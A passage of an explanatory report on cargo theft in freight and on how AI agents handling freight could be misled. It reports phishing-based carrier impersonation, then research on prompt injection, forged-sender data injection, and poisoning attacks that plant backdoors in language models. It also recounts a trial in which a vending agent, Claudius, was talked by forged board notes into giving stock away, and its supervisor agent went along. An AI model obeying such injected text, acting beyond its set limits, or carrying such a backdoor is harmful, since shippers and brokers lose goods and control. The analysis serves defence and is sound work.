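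The links install remote-management software of the kind IT departments use to maintain employees' computers. Because the software is legitimate, employees are less likely to suspect it and antivirus programs are less likely to flag it. The thieves will probably try to break into any carrier that responds to a fake load listing.

Proofpoint also found a Reddit post describing an intrusion of this kind, in which the intruder deleted bookings, blocked notifications to the dispatcher and added a device to the dispatcher's telephone extension. If the post is accurate, a broker who rang the carrier's usual number could have reached the thief. This is a single online account, although a link in it resembles one in Proofpoint's own data.

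Proofpoint has high confidence that the intruders work with organized crime groups. Its evidence is more direct for the break-ins than for the thefts, because the report does not trace any named shipment from the first email to the missing goods.

Some thieves may need only to read a company's messages. According to Gizmodo's *From Hack to Hijack*, intruders at Nolan Transport Group used messages about upcoming shipments to steal about $1.4 million worth of vapes. As at Antwerp, the thieves benefited from knowing where the goods would be.

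### The Global Protection theft

Global Protection Corp. makes condoms and lubricant. In April 2026 it lost about 103,000 units, worth roughly $1.7 million, on the way from its warehouse in Lynn, Massachusetts, to a Walmart distribution center in Pennsylvania. Ryan Findling, the company's director of operations, gave a detailed account in FreightWaves' *The price of trust*.

Findling says hackers sent a carrier a phishing email disguised as a broker agreement. They used the carrier's stolen credentials to win the load through a listing on the load board DAT. Then they posed as a broker and hired independent truckers, who collected the goods on 21 April. While the trucks were on the road, they told the drivers to go to a warehouse in the Bronx. The drivers unloaded there and received their pay.

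Several checks failed, and several chances to notice something odd were missed. The explanations in the table follow Findling's account, except those for the shipment numbers, the paperwork and the new destination, which are inferred from it.

| Check or chance to notice | Why it raised no alarm |
|---|---|
| The carrier's identity | The carrier was a real company, and the thieves had its credentials |
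| Shipment numbers at the warehouse | The thieves had won the load, so they could give the drivers the correct numbers |
| Paperwork at the warehouse | It agreed with the booking, which the thieves had made |
| The drivers | They were legitimate truckers who believed a broker had hired them |
| The carrier's email | The thieves had removed the evidence of the transaction |
| The new destination | The instruction came from the people the drivers thought they were working for |

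The warehouse staff checked the drivers' details against a booking that was itself fraudulent, so a more careful check would have given the same result. The thieves had no way to fake the delivery, however, and Global Protection learned of the theft on 23 April, when the receiver in Pennsylvania reported that the trucks had missed their appointment.

In an earlier theft of $400,000 worth of lobster from a Massachusetts cold store, the thieves faked much more than at Lynn, where the drivers needed no disguise. Brasch reports in *Oyster, crab, lobster thieves strike back-to-back in New England* that, according to the broker's chief executive, the thieves used a spoofed email address, changed the name on the truck and made a false driver's license. A close look at the license or the truck might have exposed them.

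Global Protection now requires the truck's unit number and the driver's name and phone number on the bill of lading. Warehouse staff check these against the driver's identity, call the broker for a second confirmation, and photograph the truck, the goods and the license.

The identity check would catch a driver who turned up with someone else's paperwork, but it might not have stopped the April theft. If whoever books the load also supplies the driver's name, thieves who have hired a real trucker can give his real name. The call to the broker is more promising, as long as the broker can reach the carrier through a channel the thieves don't control. The photographs would mostly help investigators.

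None of these measures covers a change of destination on the road, when only the driver can question it. Short and Murray (2025) surveyed trucking companies for the American Transportation Research Institute in *The Fight Against Cargo Theft*. Some companies advised asking the shipper directly for an updated bill of lading if a new delivery address appears on the old one. This check would probably have exposed the Bronx warehouse if the drivers had known whom to ask.

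They may not have known. Findling says the thieves used "blind shipment" techniques, in which the paperwork conceals the shipper or the receiver. A C.H. Robinson vice president warns carriers in the same survey report that thieves often label a load this way when they plan to reroute it.

This account comes from the victim. The FBI told Global Protection about an arrest without confirming that the person arrested had hijacked its shipment, and would not tell FreightWaves whether it was investigating. But the account closely matches the scheme the FBI described nine days after the trucks left Lynn.

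### What the loss figures count

According to the FBI's notice, cargo-theft losses in the United States and Canada reached nearly $725 million in 2025, up 60% from 2024, and the average loss per theft rose 36% to $273,990. The FBI does not name its source, but the figures match those in Verisk's *Cargo Theft Losses Surge to Estimated $725 Million in 2025* (2026), which reports data from CargoNet, Verisk's theft-reporting network. CargoNet counted 2,646 confirmed thefts, and multiplying that count by the average loss gives the $725 million.

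The total therefore covers all kinds of confirmed cargo theft, including trailers stolen from parking lots, although the FBI quotes it in a warning about hacking. According to CargoNet data in Short and Murray's report, fraud accounted for 25% of thefts in 2023, up from about 2% in 2018. More recently, CargoNet's Keith Lewis told Brasch that about 40% of cases involve a fraudulent company. That share would include the lobster theft, so the share involving hacked accounts is presumably smaller.

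The often-quoted $6.6 billion comes from Short and Murray's survey. In 2023, 31 carriers that had suffered thefts lost $16.2 million in goods, or $383.60 per registered truck. The researchers scaled this up to the US fleet of about 2.8 million tractor-trailers and similar trucks. They estimated losses of $457 million by assuming that 43% of trucks belonged to affected carriers, since 43% of surveyed carriers had reported a theft. They estimated $937 million by instead using 89%, the share of surveyed trucks that those carriers owned.

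The estimate also includes indirect costs, such as delays and lost sales, at three to six times the value of the stolen goods. This multiplier comes from a 1999 RAND report on the theft of high-technology hardware and may be a poor guide to what a stolen load of food costs. The resulting totals range from $1.8 billion to $6.6 billion, and indirect costs make up about six-sevenths of the headline figure.

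The $35 billion figure is even less well supported. Supply Chain Dive traced it to a Department of Homeland Security page that gives a range of $15 billion to $35 billion without a source. The head of the National Insurance Crime Bureau (NICB), an insurers' anti-fraud organization, told a Senate committee in 2025 that losses had exceeded $1 billion the year before, and attributed the $35 billion to "other estimates". Short and Murray, however, name the NICB as the figure's main source. In 2008, the NICB's head quoted a similar range, $15 billion to $30 billion, and added, "I really don't know what a good number is" (Claims Journal, 2008). The Record's *Cargo theft gets a boost from hackers using remote monitoring tools*, which reports Proofpoint's findings, repeats the $35 billion figure.

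Actual losses are surely higher than CargoNet's total, because many thefts go unreported. In Short and Murray's survey, only 53% of the brokers and other logistics companies that had suffered thefts reported all of them to the police. More than 40% of carriers do not tell their insurers about every theft, according to FreightWaves' *Fear of high premiums keeps cargo theft underreported*. In written answers to the Senate, the NICB (2025) said that victims often do not know where to report a theft. But underreporting would have to be enormous to explain the difference between $725 million and $35 billion.

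CargoNet's totals for 2024 and 2025 are reasonably comparable because it counted both years in the same way and allowed the same time for late reports. Its 2023 total of $332 million is only roughly comparable with Short and Murray's estimate of $457 million to $937 million for stolen goods, because CargoNet includes Canada and relies on reports, whereas the survey estimate covers only the United States and leaves out smaller trucks and probably many brokers' losses. Neither figure is comparable with a total that includes indirect costs.

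CargoNet's totals are a poor guide to how many carriers thieves have impersonated. In the first nine months of 2026, reported thefts fell by 25% while the average value of stolen goods rose by 72%, according to Claims Journal's *Verisk* (2026). Land Line's *Don’t be a turkey* gives CargoNet's loss estimate for the year so far as $718.9 million, almost as much as in all of 2025. A few multimillion-dollar loads can change the loss total substantially.

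Verisk's *Cargo Theft Losses More Than Double to $304 Million in Q2* (2026) reports that CargoNet counted 158 fictitious pickups, in which someone collects a load under false pretenses, in the second quarter of 2026, down from 165 a year earlier. Over the same period, incidents classed simply as theft fell from 488 to 378. Deception therefore declined less than ordinary theft, but these figures do not show a surge in it.

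### Would automated vetting catch the impostor?

Before giving a carrier freight, brokers check its registration, insurance and history. Some people think more automation would make this process less safe, because an agent that books loads in seconds removes the person who might have noticed something wrong. Others think it would be safer, because software checks every carrier in the same way, whereas a tired dispatcher skips steps.

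There is some evidence for keeping a person involved. Global Protection deliberately slowed its shipping after the theft because, Findling said, many crimes depend on a sense of urgency. Brokers in Short and Murray's survey listed "gut instinct" and asking questions among their defenses. *AI, supply chain disruptions are fueling strategic cargo theft* (Snape, 2026) quotes a claims specialist who says fraudsters take advantage of periods when companies are adding new carriers quickly. An agent makes it easier to add carriers quickly all year.

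But people under pressure are not reliable either. A Proofpoint researcher told Insurance Journal (2025) that dispatchers hurrying to win a load are willing to "throw caution to the wind". He was talking about carriers' staff who click on malicious links, so his remark is only indirect evidence about brokers who vet carriers. According to Land Line, CargoNet says thieves' tactics are more likely to succeed during holidays because of short staffing. That could justify either hiring more staff or using software that keeps working through holidays.

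Software has a clear advantage in checks that repeat the same lookups many times. Nearly all the brokers in the survey described vetting procedures, which included software for the initial check, continuous monitoring of approved carriers, and flags on carriers that fraudsters had already impersonated. Before every booking, a program can check whether a carrier's contact details or insurance have changed since last month. This could catch the changes to federal records that the FBI describes, which a dispatcher in a hurry might never look for.

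A cybersecurity engineer at a US trucking association similarly argues in The Trucker that automated monitoring can spot unusual logins, cancelled loads and unexpected route changes much faster than people can. He gives no measurements to support this, and warns that poorly governed AI can create its own risks.

Vetting, whoever does it, can miss a hijacked carrier because it checks whether the carrier is trustworthy, and the carrier may well be. CargoNet's second-quarter data are consistent with this. Thefts by criminals who had bought reputable trucking companies fell significantly, but schemes using hacked email or misdirected shipments continued at a steady level. CargoNet does not say that better vetting caused the fall, so the data are only suggestive. In January it had predicted that thieves would increasingly misdirect loads already assigned to legitimate carriers, which gets around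 checks made at the time of booking.

None of this evidence compares an agent with a dispatcher on the same loads. The Global Protection case counts against both views, because warehouse staff and drivers handled the shipment and noticed nothing, while software checking the carrier's record would probably have approved the carrier, a real company with a good history.

Companies have more reason to use software for routine checks on carriers, and to slow down when goods leave the warehouse or a destination changes. They can also combine the two. C.H. Robinson's agent handles 5,500 truckload orders a day. If software held back 1% of them (an invented rate) because the carrier's details had recently changed, staff would have 55 to look into each day. They would still need a source of information other than the carrier's own email account.

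### Thieves' use of AI and attacks on a company's AI

Most warnings about AI and cargo theft concern criminals who use AI to deceive people. The engineer writing in The Trucker says that attackers use it to produce flawless phishing emails, fake voice calls and counterfeit shipping documents. The claims specialist says only that generative AI "could" help criminals analyze freight information and write convincing messages. Neither gives a count of cases. The FBI's notice and Proofpoint's report describe the thefts without mentioning AI, which suggests that thieves don't need it.

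If AI improves the thieves' emails, bad grammar will become a less useful warning sign. Some signs on the FBI's list would still be useful, such as a misspelled company domain, a free email account or an unexpected rule that forwards a company's mail. Controls on what employees can install would work equally well against well-written and clumsy emails.

An attack on a company's AI would target a broker's agent. If the agent could award loads and send drivers their instructions, a thief who had hijacked a carrier's email account could bid for a load and later ask the agent to pass on a new delivery address. This would be a false-data attack, and the thief wouldn't need AI to write the messages. They would come from the carrier's real account, so an agent that checked only the sender's address would find nothing wrong.

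## Shipping documents and messages that mislead an agent

If a broker let an agent act on emailed delivery instructions, one false message could send a truck to a thief's warehouse. The best evidence on how easily a message can mislead an agent comes from experiments on agents that handle email, web pages and software projects. A newspaper's trial of a vending-machine agent also provides evidence from a real but very small deployment.

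### Why a model can mistake content for instructions

A language model receives its input as one sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For a freight agent, the sequence might contain the broker's standing instructions, an employee's request and the text of an emailed delivery order. Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production* (2026), which covers a report by the software security group OWASP, explains that there is no reliable way to mark some tokens as commands and others as data.

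Conventional software can keep instructions and data apart. A well-built database stores a command typed into an address field as an address, without running it. A language model has to infer from wording and layout which parts of its input are instructions. Developers train models to ignore commands in documents, but training only makes the right response more likely. OpenAI admitted in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

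Misleading instructions are probably harder to guard against in freight documents because these documents also contain legitimate instructions. A delivery order may include instructions for the driver to call an hour ahead and use the rear gate, so an agent that ignored every instruction in a document would be of little use.

### Two altered delivery orders

Suppose an attacker emails an altered delivery order for the Chicago batteries to an agent that dispatches the truck. The order could give the correct address but include a hidden instruction in the remarks to send the truck to a rented yard. Or it could contain no hidden instruction and give the yard's address in the address field.

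A filter that looks for commands addressed to software can catch the hidden line, but not reliably. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that an attacker can use wording that isn't in the filter's examples, split the text across several documents or hide it in an ordinary field. SC Media's *Operating inside the lethal trifecta* cites research in which human testers got past all 12 defences they attacked.

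The filter cannot detect the false address, because an address belongs in the address field and nothing in the document shows that this one is wrong. Someone has to compare it with the booking or ask the buyer.

The broker might therefore tell its agent to accept new addresses only from the buyer. This helps only if the agent can identify who sent a message, and an attacker may be able to forge the sender's identity too.

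### Forged senders and other trusted data

Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) studied attacks that forge the records an agent reads, in *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*. An agent receives an email as a record with labelled fields. The mail service fills in the sender, and whoever wrote the email controls the body. In an agent data injection attack, the attacker writes a body that imitates the layout of another record with a different sender. The mail software still treats this as one email, but the model may read it as two, one of them apparently from a person the user trusts. The imitation need not be exact, because a model interprets layout loosely.

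Choi and colleagues define agent data injection by how the model treats the attacker's text. The model receives instructions, trusted data (such as the sender's name) and untrusted data (such as the body of an email), and the attacker can add text only to the untrusted data. An ordinary prompt injection succeeds if the model responds almost as if the added text were part of its instructions, while agent data injection succeeds if the model responds almost as if the text were part of the trusted data. The researchers class agent data injection as a form of prompt injection, but the added text doesn't need to contain an instruction, so the attack also resembles a false-data attack.

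With the plainly false address, A stays in U and the agent uses it anyway. Choi and colleagues distinguish their work from a similar case, Zhang and colleagues' study of invented experience hidden in résumés. The success rates Choi and colleagues report therefore measure how often models accept forged senders and similar data, and are weak evidence of how often an agent would accept a false address.

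The researchers first attacked existing products. On a test shopping site, a product review could make three browser agents (Claude in Chrome, Google's Antigravity and Nanobrowser) click a button the attacker had chosen, such as "Buy Now". Three coding agents, Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI, ran a stranger's command because it seemed to come from someone in charge of the project. The test closest to freight used ChatGPT and Claude connected to email. When the user asked who had sent a message, both named the forged sender. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic acknowledged the problems the researchers reported.

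Asking the user for approval did not stop these attacks. Claude in Chrome asked for permission to click on the site but did not identify the button. The coding agents showed the user their reasons for running the command, and those reasons included the false claim about who had recommended it. A dispatcher who approves an address change because the screen shows "requested by the buyer" would be in the same position as these users.

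### Success rates and defences

Choi and colleagues then tested six models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 157 cases, with questions such as who had sent an email. With no added defence, 31.3% to 43.3% of attacks succeeded on records in JSON, a common format for labelled data, and 33.3% to 100% succeeded on web-page data.

A test with complete agents used AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, chat, banking and travel tasks. The agent ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and faced 935 ordinary prompt injections, which plant instructions, and 108 agent data injections, which plant forged data. Without added defences, 0.2% of the prompt injections succeeded, compared with 49.1% of the data injections.

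| Defence | How it works | Data injections that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| None added | The model relies on its training | 49.1% |
| Input filter | Scans incoming text for planted instructions | 50.0% |
| Output monitor | A second model checks whether each action fits the user's request | 45.4% |
| Planning first | The agent makes its plan before it reads outside data | 40.7% |
| Randomised field names | Adds an unpredictable code to the name of each genuine field | 28.7% |
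| Two models | The model that reads outside data cannot take actions | 25.0% |
| Provenance tracking, normal | Labels data by origin and limits how the agent may use it | 23.1% |
| Action policies | Limits the agent's actions and the values it may enter | 22.2% |
| Provenance tracking, strict | Also follows indirect influence from one piece of data to another | 0% |

The input filter detected 326 of the 935 prompt injections but none of the 108 data injections. The output monitor did little better because the agent was still doing the task the user had requested, but using false data. The monitor flagged 14 attacks for human review but correctly explained just one, so a reviewer who relied on its explanations could have checked the wrong thing.

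Provenance tracking labels each piece of data with its source and keeps the label when the agent copies or summarizes the data. A broker could use it to require that every delivery address come from the booking system. The software would then reject the rented yard's address because it came from an emailed document, without checking whether the address was correct.

The strict version of CaMeL, a design from Google DeepMind, stopped every attack but cut the number of ordinary tasks the agent completed from 83 of 96 (86.5%) to 35 (36.5%). The normal version let attacks through, partly because a programming error dropped some labels. According to SC Media, no mainstream agent software has adopted CaMeL.

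Randomised identifiers have much smaller drawbacks. The software adds a code to each genuine field name, and an attacker who cannot predict the code cannot make a convincing copy. OpenAI's browser, ChatGPT Atlas, already gave page elements random identifiers, and the button attack failed against it. In AgentDojo, random codes reduced the attack success rate to 28.7%, and the agent still completed 83.3% of its ordinary tasks.

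Most of the attacks that still worked added a fake item to a list, such as an invented payment in a history the agent was adding up. An extra container in a cargo list might work the same way. Randomisation protects only data with labelled fields or identifiers, so it would not help with a scanned delivery order or the text of an email. It also would not protect against a false address in a genuine field.

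Choi and colleagues also tried stripping quotation marks, brackets and similar characters from outside text. This blocked nearly all the attacks on JSON records, but the models' accuracy on harmless questions fell from 81.2–84.8% to 67.9–72.3%, because web addresses and file names need some of those characters.

### The Wall Street Journal's vending machine

The Wall Street Journal's vending-machine trial involved lies and forged documents, but no imitation of data formats. In mid-November 2025, Anthropic and the startup Andon Labs set up a snack shop in the newspaper's office. An agent named Claudius ordered the stock, set the prices and dealt with staff over the workplace chat service Slack. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1313* dates the newspaper's report to 18 December. To Vima republished columnist Joanna Stern's full account.

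Claudius first ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and followed its rules while only a handful of people used the chat. Then the newspaper opened the chat to nearly 70 journalists. One of them, Katherine Long, spent more than 140 messages persuading Claudius to declare a free-for-all. Another, Rob Barry, cited an invented company rule and told it to stop charging, and it cut every price to zero. It also bought a PlayStation 5 and a live fish, gave both away, and was soon more than $1,000 in the red.

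Anthropic moved Claudius to a newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, and added a second agent, Seymour Cash, to supervise it. Claudius went back to refusing discounts. Long then gave it a PDF that presented the shop as a public-benefit corporation with a mission to bring "fun, joy and excitement" to the staff, and forged notes of a board meeting. According to the notes, the board had suspended Seymour's power to approve decisions and halted all for-profit sales. Claudius passed these claims on to Seymour, which accepted them after some discussion, and everything was free again.

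Neither agent seems to have had a way to check whether the board existed. Seymour learned of the board's decision from Claudius, so it was not an independent check. A freight company that used one agent to review another would have the same problem if both relied on the same forged email.

The trial is weak evidence of how often purchasing agents would fail in ordinary business, because the journalists were trying to break the agent and had three weeks to do it. Anthropic and Andon Labs suggested that Claudius might have lost track of its goals as its conversation history grew, and Anthropic's Logan Graham said the model had fewer safeguards than the versions customers use. Newer models may also be harder to persuade.

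The trial does show how an agent's permissions determine the damage. Claudius could set any price, including zero. If the checkout software had enforced a minimum price, the forged board notes could not have made the snacks free. A freight purchasing agent could similarly have a cap on what it pays for a truck, but the cap would not stop it from hiring an impostor at the normal rate.

### Prompt injection outside the laboratory

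People have also begun to plant instructions for agents on public web pages. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* (2026) describes research by Google and the security company Forcepoint. Google scanned an archive that collects 2 to 3 billion pages a month and found 32% more malicious cases in February 2026 than in November 2025. Forcepoint found one page containing the details of a PayPal payment and instructions for any agent able to make it. Neither company found a sophisticated, coordinated campaign, although Forcepoint thought templates shared between sites suggested organized work.

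The researchers found planted text, but this does not show that an agent obeyed it. Google's scan also covered only public pages, so it could not have found an altered delivery order in a broker's inbox.

*Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reports that criminals were developing tools to attack agents in this way by August. Attackers can also reach agents through add-ons. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find a New AI Attack Path* describes a study by the security vendor Ox Security, which analyzed 542,207 open-source components between July and October 2026. Prompt injection and tool poisoning, which hides misleading directions in a tool the agent uses, appeared in 22% of flagged MCP servers (connectors that link agents to outside tools) and 26% of flagged "skills" (packaged instructions for agents). These percentages cover only components that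 Ox had already flagged, so they do not show how common such attacks are among all components. A freight company that installs a ready-made connector for container tracking could introduce such instructions into its own systems.

### How well current models resist

*Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) quotes figures that Anthropic published in July on how well language models resist planted instructions. In a test by the security firm Gray Swan, an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Claude Opus 5, compared with 5.5% against its predecessor, Opus 4.8. The rate was 16.5% for Muse Spark and 20.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

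Single attempts against Opus 5 succeeded 0.2% of the time. If that rate held for freight email and attempts were independent, an attacker who sent 500 different messages could expect about one success. Real attempts are not independent, since a model that resists one attack may resist similar ones for the same reason. Still, a low rate per message is less reassuring when anyone can write to the inbox.

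The success rate of attacks also depends heavily on the software around the model. VentureBeat's *Anthropic’s browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged* reports that additional safeguards cut successful attacks on Opus 4.8 in a browser from 31.5% to 0.5%. It also reports that no attacks succeeded against the older Opus 4.6 in a restricted coding environment. When the same model operated a graphical interface without safeguards, the success rate was 17.8% on one attempt and 78.6% within 200 attempts. The Decoder reports no successful attacks on Opus 5 in 129 browser scenarios, but those tests used Anthropic's own software, and a broker that connects the same model to its own system may not get the same protection.

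In September, Anthropic released Opus 5.5, which roughly matched or outperformed Opus 5 on every prompt injection test in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). However, it refused malicious requests less often than the other models in Anthropic's agent tests. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced two newer models on 9 November.

An agent can also score well because the test is narrow. VentureBeat notes that OpenAI's report on GPT-5.5 covered only known attacks on connectors. In *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, Zorz (2026) describes research in which training on more attacks left agents easier to hijack. Zorz also warns that a large collection may contain the same attack many times.

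The published rates mainly come from tests of planted instructions, so they do not show how well models resist false data. Newer models may do better than GPT-5.2 did on the forged data in AgentDojo, but a false address would still be hard to detect for any model that sees only the delivery order.

### Which conditions hold for a broker's agent

One condition of Choi and colleagues' experiments, that outsiders can write what the agent reads, also holds in freight, although they did not test a freight agent. C.H. Robinson's quote and order agents, for example, work from customers' emails.

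The attacker must also know how the agent lays out its data, and this condition is less certain to hold. The researchers found the layouts by reading public code, observing the software or extracting the information from the model. A broker's private system would probably be harder to study, unless it used a common email connector. An attacker who only wants to supply a false address doesn't need to know the layout, because an ordinary-looking delivery order is enough.

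The agent must also be able to act on the false information. In the experiments, it could click buttons, run commands or send payments. It is not publicly known whether C.H. Robinson's agents can change delivery addresses, so the experiments don't show whether this attack would work there.

### Rules outside the model

A broker can block some of these attacks with a rule, even if the model gets no better at spotting them. The rule has to run in ordinary software, because the model may fail to follow a rule written in its instructions. SC Media describes a setup in which the model proposes an action and a fixed policy outside the model determines whether it is carried out.

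For the Chicago shipment, the rule could be that nobody can change a delivery address by email. The agent could read the request and open a case, but its account would have no permission to edit the address. An employee would then call the buyer on a number already on file. This would stop the hidden instruction, the false address and the forged sender, since none of them gives the agent permission to edit the address. It would also stop a request from a thief who had taken over the buyer's real mailbox.

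The table gives this rule and three others that a broker might use. They are illustrations based on the cases above, and Choi and colleagues did not test them.

| Rule | What it would block | What could still get through |
|---|---|---|
| No address change by email | Diversion of a booked shipment by email | A false address in the original booking |
| Delivery only to addresses the customer has approved | A new order that names a thief's yard | A false entry in the approved list |
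| Hold the truck if the delivery order and booking differ | An altered delivery order | A false order that matches a false booking |
| Minimum and maximum prices | A free shipment or an absurd fee | A false fee within the normal range |

These rules need to cover the values the agent enters as well as the type of action. In the AgentDojo test, action policies blocked attacks when they restricted the specific value the attacker had forged. Help Net Security describes a flaw in the coding tool Cursor that let attackers misuse commands on an approved list. Those commands ran automatically, which made the attack easier. Similarly, a freight agent with general permission to "update an order" could use it to correct a telephone number or to send the truck to another city.

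Under Meta's "Agents Rule of Two", an agent working without human approval should have no more than two of three abilities: reading untrusted content, reaching sensitive data or systems, and communicating with the outside world or changing things in it. An agent that reads customers' emails, opens shipment records and redirects trucks has all three, so it would need a person's approval to act.

Approval works only if the employee can see what is changing. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* warns that a request for permission to "continue" hides the decision. The approval screen should show the old address, the new one and the message that prompted the change. The screen should take the sender from the mail system and the old address from the booking, because the agent's summary may repeat the forgery. The employee would still have to call the buyer, since the screen cannot show whether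 the new address is genuine.

These rules also delay honest customers' shipments. If the Chicago warehouse really has flooded, the driver may have to wait with a container of batteries until someone reaches the buyer. But the delay affects only shipments whose address changes, whereas strict provenance tracking stopped the agent in AgentDojo from completing more than half of its ordinary tasks.

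## Poisoned training data and reference files

Data poisoning corrupts a model's training examples or reference files before anyone emails a request to change a shipment's address. A broker can protect a booked shipment by refusing such requests, but this does not prevent poisoning. The evidence on poisoning comes from laboratory experiments, none of which used shipment records.

### The 250-document experiment

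Developers usually build a language model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns from a huge body of text, much of it from the public web. In fine-tuning, developers train it further on a smaller set of examples so that it follows instructions or does a particular job. A freight company would probably buy or download a pretrained model and might fine-tune it on its own documents.

Earlier researchers assumed that an attacker controlled a fixed share of the pretraining text, such as 0.1%, which would be an impractical amount for a large model. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether the number of poisoned documents matters more than their share.

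The researchers trained models from scratch with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters, the numbers a model adjusts as it learns. They trained each size on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a standard ratio, or 12 billion tokens for the smallest model and 260 billion for the largest. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and twice that amount. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the text and ran every combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

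The poisoned documents were meant to make the models write gibberish whenever a certain phrase appeared. Each document contained a little ordinary text, then the phrase, then several hundred random tokens. To test the models, the researchers gave them 300 passages with and without the phrase and measured the perplexity of the output, a score of how improbable the text is. When perplexity rose by more than 50, the text had visibly broken down.

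With 250 poisoned documents, models of every size tested wrote gibberish after the trigger phrase, with perplexity increases of more than 200, and wrote normally without it. The attack failed with 100 documents. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the smallest model's training text and 0.00016% of the largest model's. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this did not protect it, possibly because larger models learn more from each example, which may offset the dilution.

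Fine-tuning gave a similar result. The researchers trained Meta's Llama 3.1 8B to obey harmful requests when a trigger was present and refuse them otherwise. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the number of clean examples rose from 1,000 to 100,000. In another test, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo learned to switch from English to German. Between 50 and 90 poisoned examples were enough for a success rate above 80%, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples.

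The researchers fitted a formula to the GPT-3.5 results, S = (2/n)^(0.9^k), where S is the success rate, n is the size of the dataset and k is the number of poisoned examples. According to this formula, if the dataset grows from 1,000 to 100,000 examples, an attacker needs only about five more poisoned examples to reach the same success rate. The formula is based on one set of experiments, and the researchers warn that other formulas could fit the same data.

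### Harder behaviours and later experiments

Gibberish is an easy behaviour to plant. Anthropic cautions that the pattern may not hold for larger models or more harmful behaviours. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that the result does not prove 250 documents could teach a leading model to steal data.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) later tested a more complex behaviour in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*. Their backdoor was meant to make an agent run an attacker's command. They pretrained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of which were poisoned. They then used only clean data to train the models as agents that operate a computer.

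The attack still worked after the clean training. The researchers gave the agent 32 attempts at each task and counted the attack as successful if any attempt contained the command. When the trigger was an ordinary kind of file location, the success rate was 13.1% for the smallest model, 51.9% for the middle one and 92.7% for the largest. When the trigger was a rare string that the attacker had to insert into the task, the success rate was only 10.5% even for the largest model.

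Hu and colleagues also tested the rare string with much smaller amounts of poison. With 2,500 documents, or about 500,000 tokens, the success rate was 1.4% in a single run. Souly and colleagues needed slightly less poisoned text than this to produce gibberish reliably. The two experiments differ in too many ways for an exact comparison, but a complex action probably needs far more poison than a simple one.

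Evidence from fine-tuning also supports the finding that the number of poisoned examples an attack needs stays nearly constant as the dataset grows. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports an attack that makes a model reveal its training data. With 100 poisoned examples, the share of data that one model reproduced almost word for word stayed between 6.48% and 7.51% as the dataset grew from 2,500 to 10,000 examples, and the share for a second model stayed between 5.96% and 6.34%.

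The poisoned share of the training data still matters if the attacker wants to make a model worse at everything. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) found in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* that the loss of quality on clean text roughly follows Cε^a, where ε is the poisoned share and C and a depend on the model and its training. They used larger poisoned shares than backdoor studies do. A freight company would also notice a model that was worse at everything sooner than one that mishandled a single shipper.

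### 250 records among a million shipments

If an attacker corrupts 250 of the million shipment records that a freight company uses to train a model, 0.025% of the records are poisoned. This is about 150 times the share that made the 13-billion-parameter model write gibberish, so the attack might look easy.

The comparison proves little, because the experiment's main finding was that the share of poisoned documents hardly matters. The number of documents is also a poor guide, since those in the experiment averaged 1,680 tokens and a shipment record may be much shorter. At a hypothetical 100 tokens per record, 250 records would contain about 6% as much text as 250 of the poisoned documents. The freight model would also have to learn a harder task, which is to give one shipper a believable wrong answer while handling the others correctly.

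However, a freight company is more likely to fine-tune a model than to pretrain one, and the fine-tuning attacks needed fewer than 250 examples, so the number of records might not be the attacker's main difficulty. Anthropic argues that attackers are limited mostly by whether they can get data into the training set at all. For a freight company, this depends on who can write its records and who checks them before training.

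### An alert screener that ignored one user

The experiment closest to freight screening involved computer security alerts. *On The Dangers of Poisoned LLMs In Security Automation* (Karlsen and Eilertsen, 2025) describes a hypothetical security team that uses a model to discard harmless alerts. The team switches to a fine-tuned version with a better benchmark score, unaware that someone has trained it to dismiss every alert about one employee.

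The researchers wrote 1,000 artificial alerts about suspicious programs, 850 of them harmless and 150 malicious. To poison this dataset, they added 100 malicious alerts about the chosen employee and labelled them all harmless. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 (8 billion parameters) and Qwen3 (4 billion), and tested each on 100 more malicious alerts about the same employee.

| Model | Training | Accuracy on the general test | Chosen employee's malicious alerts dismissed |
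|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | No fine-tuning | 18.0% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 | Clean data | 96% | 20% |
| Llama 3.1 | Poisoned data | 82.7% | 100% |
| Qwen3 | No fine-tuning | 17.3% | 0% |
| Qwen3 | Clean data | 86% | 71% |
| Qwen3 | Poisoned data | 82.7% | 100% |

Karlsen and Eilertsen conclude that the poisoned models' apparent large improvement hides a complete failure. These models scored better than the models without fine-tuning but worse than those trained on clean data.

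But the backdoor may not have been selective. Both poisoned models scored exactly 82.7%, and Qwen3 without fine-tuning scored 17.3%, which add up to 100%. The scores would add up this way if the original Qwen3 called every alert malicious and the poisoned models called every alert harmless. The paper does not report how many malicious alerts about other employees the poisoned models caught, so they may have missed all of them.

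The experiment still suggests that accuracy scores can mislead. If 99% of a carrier's shipments are harmless, a model that clears every shipment is 99% accurate. The poison's effect on Qwen3 is hard to judge because the clean version already dismissed 71% of the chosen employee's malicious alerts. The researchers acknowledge that real security logs are far more varied than their artificial alerts.

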